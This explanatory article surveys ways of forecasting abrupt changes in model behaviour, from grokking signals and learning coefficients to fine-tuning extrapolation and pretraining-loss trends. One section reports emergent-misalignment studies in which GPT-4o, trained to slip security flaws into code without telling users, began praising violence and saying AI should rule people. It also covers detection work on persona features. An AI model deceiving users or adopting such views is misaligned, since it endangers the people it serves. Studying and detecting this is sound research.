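A smooth curve can also be hard to forecast from. If answers are 20 tokens long and errors are independent, a forecast that a model will get 98% of tokens right, give or take one percentage point, implies that it will get between 54% and 82% of whole answers right. Multiple-choice scores are even harder to predict, as Schaeffer and other colleagues argued in 2024, because they depend on the probability the model gives each wrong option as well as the right one.

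Still, choosing a better measure has made some forecasts possible. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions, recorded before training finished, of GPT-4's success on sets of programming problems. The company extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were close for most of the sets, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The report also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The programming forecasts concerned how well one large model would do on a known task, which is easier than predicting an unfamiliar change in behaviour.

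### Early warnings of grokking

Unlike Nanda and colleagues' measures, the signal in Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, can work while training is still under way. Golwala gave small transformers held-out arithmetic problems, grouped the internal states by correct answer, and calculated

ILDR = (average squared distance between the centres of the groups) / (average squared distance of the states from their own group's centre).

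The ratio rises as the internal states for problems with the same answer become more similar. If the distances from the states to their centres halve and the centres don't move, the ratio quadruples. Golwala used the ratio at step 3,000 as a baseline and raised a flag when the ratio passed 2.5 times that. He chose this threshold from one trial run and kept it fixed, so the later runs were a fair test of it.

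The main test used multiplication modulo 97 and eight random starts. For comparison, Golwala also flagged when the weights had shrunk by a quarter and when a running average of the gradient had halved.

| Signal | Runs with a flag before 95% held-out accuracy | Average lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ILDR | 8 of 8 | 950 |
| Size of the weights | 0 of 8 | −450 |
| Running average of the gradient | 3 of 8 | −1,862 |

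ILDR was clearly the best of the three, but its lead of 950 steps is less useful than it sounds because Golwala counted the steps until accuracy reached 95%, and accuracy starts to rise before then. In a separate experiment with five runs, held-out accuracy only 200 steps after the flag was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In most of these runs, someone watching the ordinary accuracy curve would have noticed the change at about the same time. ILDR needs the same held-out problems and answers as that curve, so the fairest comparison would be with a flag raised when accuracy passes, say, 5%, but Golwala did not test this.

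The lead also depended on how much of the table the network trained on. It was 3,400 steps with 20% of the table and 500 with 30%. With 40%, the flag came 500 steps after generalization, and with 50% it came at the same time. Golwala attributes this to the internal reorganization and the rise in accuracy happening together when there is plenty of data. That may be true, but the method takes its baseline at step 3,000, and the last two networks reached 95% accuracy at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so it had almost no chance to give a warning.

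On the table for reordering five objects, the flag came at step 5,400 and generalization at step 20,200. This is the longest lead in the paper, but it comes from a single run in which the other two signals also came more than 12,000 steps early. When the flag did come before generalization, its lead ranged from 200 steps to almost 15,000, so it is little help in estimating when generalization will occur. Golwala concedes that ILDR does not predict how long generalization will take.

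Golwala's results also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every network that Golwala left alone eventually generalized. A better test would use the networks from Power and colleagues that never generalized.

Golwala also cut weight decay to a tenth of its value at the moment of the flag, which delayed generalization from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average. Golwala takes this as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition behind the change. But weight decay affects grokking in any case. Showing that the moment of the flag is special would require making the same cut at other times and finding a smaller effect.

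### The local learning coefficient

A more general candidate comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Take a network's current weights and consider all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is higher by less than some small amount ε. The volume V of that region shrinks as ε does, roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

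With a single weight w and a loss of w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the region ten times smaller, so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so the same change in ε shrinks the region only by a factor of about three, and λ is 1/4. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings do about as well, so the solution is simpler in the sense that specifying it takes less precision.

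Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues, in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), instead sample weights near the current ones and calculate

λ ≈ n × (average loss of the samples − current loss) / ln n,

where n is the number of training examples.

The coefficient λ could help predict when behaviour will change. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the network's parameters by how well it fits the data, favours the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples and L is the loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 50. With 1,000 examples, the learner favours the simple solution, which scores 169 against 395. With 10,000 examples, it favours the accurate one, which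 scores 961 against 1,092. The switch happens at about 7,100 examples. The learner's preference can therefore change quickly even when the data accumulate steadily.

Networks learn by gradient descent, however, and the theory does not predict when gradient descent will move from one solution to another. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, used the coefficient to divide the training of small transformers into stages, with boundaries where its curve levelled off. The stages matched changes detected by other measures, including the formation of induction heads. This is good evidence that the coefficient responds to real changes inside a network. But the researchers used the whole curve to draw the boundaries, and during training a plateau is hard to recognize until it has ended. They did not use the coefficient to warn of coming changes,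 so there is no record of hits and false alarms to compare with ILDR's.

### Training a weaker model on the task

A model that fails a test may still be close to having the ability being tested. Snell, Wallace and colleagues looked for such abilities in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) by fine-tuning models, which means training already trained models further on a small, specialized set of examples. A model that does no better than chance with only a few examples in its prompt may do well after fine-tuning on the task. With more fine-tuning examples, weaker models can also rise above chance.

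Snell and colleagues measured how the number of fine-tuning examples changed how strong a model must be to do a task. They then extrapolated to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to estimate how strong a model must be without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, they could in some cases predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power as those they used.

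The researchers left out of the fit stronger models that could already do the tasks. This is a fair test of the method, though it is easier than forecasting an ability that no model has shown. The method also needs training examples of the task, so it can find only abilities that somebody has thought to look for. Within those limits, it estimates how far away the change is, which ILDR does not.

### Results that depend on the random seed

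Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, can end with different behaviour. Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this variation can also create apparent jumps in performance as models get larger. When each run either learns a task almost perfectly or fails, a larger model may just have a better chance of success. Suppose the chance is 10% for the smallest of five models and rises by 20 percentage points with each increase in size. A researcher who trains each model once will probably see a sudden leap, and repeating the experiment may move the leap to a different size, but the average over many runs would rise steadily.

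In such cases a forecast should be a probability, and the share of small runs that succeed might be an early sign. Estimating that share takes many runs. Companies seldom train their largest models more than once, so even an accurate forecast of a 70% chance would leave them unsure what their one run will do.

Li and colleagues trained transformers to judge strings of brackets, and all of them got at least 99% of familiar strings right. But changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, sometimes changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points. This gave the researchers a reason to look inside each network instead of relying on its training settings.

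### Reading the coming rule from inside the network

Li and colleagues tried to predict whether each model would follow the nesting rule or the equal-numbers rule on strings where the two give different answers, using only the model's internal activity on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues recorded how much attention each head paid to every bracket from the end of the string, where the model outputs its answer. A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, as they do at the first bracket of ")(". If a head's attention cleanly separated these positions from the others in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds, they called the head hierarchical and predicted that the model would follow the nesting rule.

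Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The method missed 32% of the models that followed the rule, so its negative predictions were less reliable than its positive ones.

The result was weaker for the 79 models that turned English statements into questions. The head used as a predictor attended to the auxiliary of the main clause, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." Of the 59 models with this head, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule, and those models made up 85% of all that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the rule, so predicting that every model would do so would have been right 67% of the time. Using the head raises that only to about 72%.

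Li and colleagues also tested their predictors on bracket models they had left out of the fitting. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

| Basis for the prediction | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
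| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The number of layers and the weight decay predicted the rule better than anything inside the network when other models with the same settings were available. For a new combination of settings, they were almost useless, while the internal features kept much of their predictive value. The second comparison matters more because people mostly need forecasts for models unlike the ones they already know.

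The study also found that some models followed a rule the researchers had not intended. Of 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. They did not do this on familiar strings, where the shortcut would have misjudged half of the strings that break both rules. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut remained from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings. A forecast based only on the two intended rules would have been wrong about all 18 models.

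Some heads also changed their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The most common kind of hierarchical head attends to the offending positions if the last bracket is at one of them, and to the other positions otherwise. In the unfamiliar strings, the last bracket is never at an offending position, so these heads should have attended to the other positions, but a quarter of them attended to the offending ones. A description of a head that is accurate on familiar data may therefore fail on the unfamiliar data that a forecast is about.

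These predictions identify which rule a finished model will follow, but not when it adopted that rule. Many of the models adopted the nesting rule long after they had mastered the familiar strings. If the heads were already present during that interval, they could also be used to predict the change before it happens. Examining closely spaced checkpoints could show whether the heads were present that early.

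### Narrow fine-tuning that changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that does not appear in the new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising violence or saying that AI should rule over people. The original model did not do this, and neither did one trained on similar code that users had requested for a security class. In a version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, the team reported rates as high as 50% in some models.

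*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before this result was published found it highly unexpected. They knew the training would make the model write insecure code, but did not predict which other behaviours would change.

Turner and colleagues then looked for a sudden transition, using smaller models and training examples such as bad medical advice. They fine-tuned only a very small addition to the network, which could push the network's internal state in just one direction. That direction turned sharply within a short window of training. Misaligned behaviour also rose abruptly in that window, most visibly when the researchers amplified the addition. Without amplification, behaviour changed more gradually, so how sudden the change looks depends partly on how it is tested.

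The overall size of the gradient peaked around the time of the turn. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, found that the model's answers changed after this peak. The peak might therefore serve as a warning, and it is easy to record. However, one can recognize a peak only once it has passed, and gradients also grow and shrink for ordinary reasons. Measuring the rate of false alarms would require many harmless fine-tuning runs.

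Another possible warning comes from patterns of internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared models before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found a pattern, associated with morally dubious characters in text, that was active to a different degree in misaligned models than in the others. When they trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, the pattern was already more active with only 5% incorrect answers, although their tests of behaviour found no misalignment. Such a rise could warn a developer that training data is risky before any bad answers appear. It does not predict the training step at which behaviour will change, because the researchers compared separate models trained on different mixtures. They also found the pattern by studying models that had already become misaligned,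 so a different kind of misconduct might not activate it.

### Forecasts that rest on the loss

Training loss is the oldest signal and the easiest to obtain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same kind of text and tested them at many checkpoints. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On several harder tests, including school mathematics, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The flat stretch remained when they used continuous scores, which is evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump.

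A forecaster could predict when an ability will appear by extending the loss curve until it reaches such a threshold. But Du and colleagues found the thresholds by observing models that crossed them, so the threshold for an ability that no model yet has is unknown. The 2.2 threshold also cannot be applied to models that use a different tokenizer or are tested on different text.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should rely on the loss much more heavily, using it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. The measurements are log-perplexities, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "chocolate"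 after the first three words, does the same for every other token, and averages the results. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. As typical probabilities for the correct token, these are 37%, 40% and 47%. The post forecasts further "transformative capabilities" at between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%.

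The predicted date for models reaching that range depends on which part of the curve one extends. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 OpenAI models. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A careful forecast made in January 2026 would therefore have been wrong by years, even if the forecaster had known exactly what models can do at each level of loss.

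Nothing in the earlier points showed that the trend was about to change. The two-line fit also cannot show how long the new rate will last, because METR estimated the date of the break from the same few models that the fit describes. How long it lasts depends partly on the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of LessWrong forum posts, proposes that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the fast decline should end when the company has caught up. If AI systems are now speeding up the research, the decline could continue or steepen. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the break comes partly from the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's set of test text was small and that the way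 its models divide text into tokens changed along the way.

The link between loss and ability can also shift. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that log-perplexity can forecast the model's strength at the end of this stage but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability.

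Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this drift in open-weight models. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. A loss threshold for an ability therefore goes out of date, because later models reach the ability at a higher loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models.

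Capability scores and pretraining loss have changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several trend lines by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and found that three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time developers introduced models trained to reason step by step. According to OpenAI's figures, pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. When the loss did begin to fall quickly in 2026, two broad indices of capability stayed on their existing trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A forecaster watching only the loss would have missed the first acceleration and might have announced a second one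 that the indices did not show.

OpenAI made its forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but it will be hard to evaluate because it does not specify the capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A testable forecast would specify a test, a score and a level of loss before the model exists, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4's programming problems.
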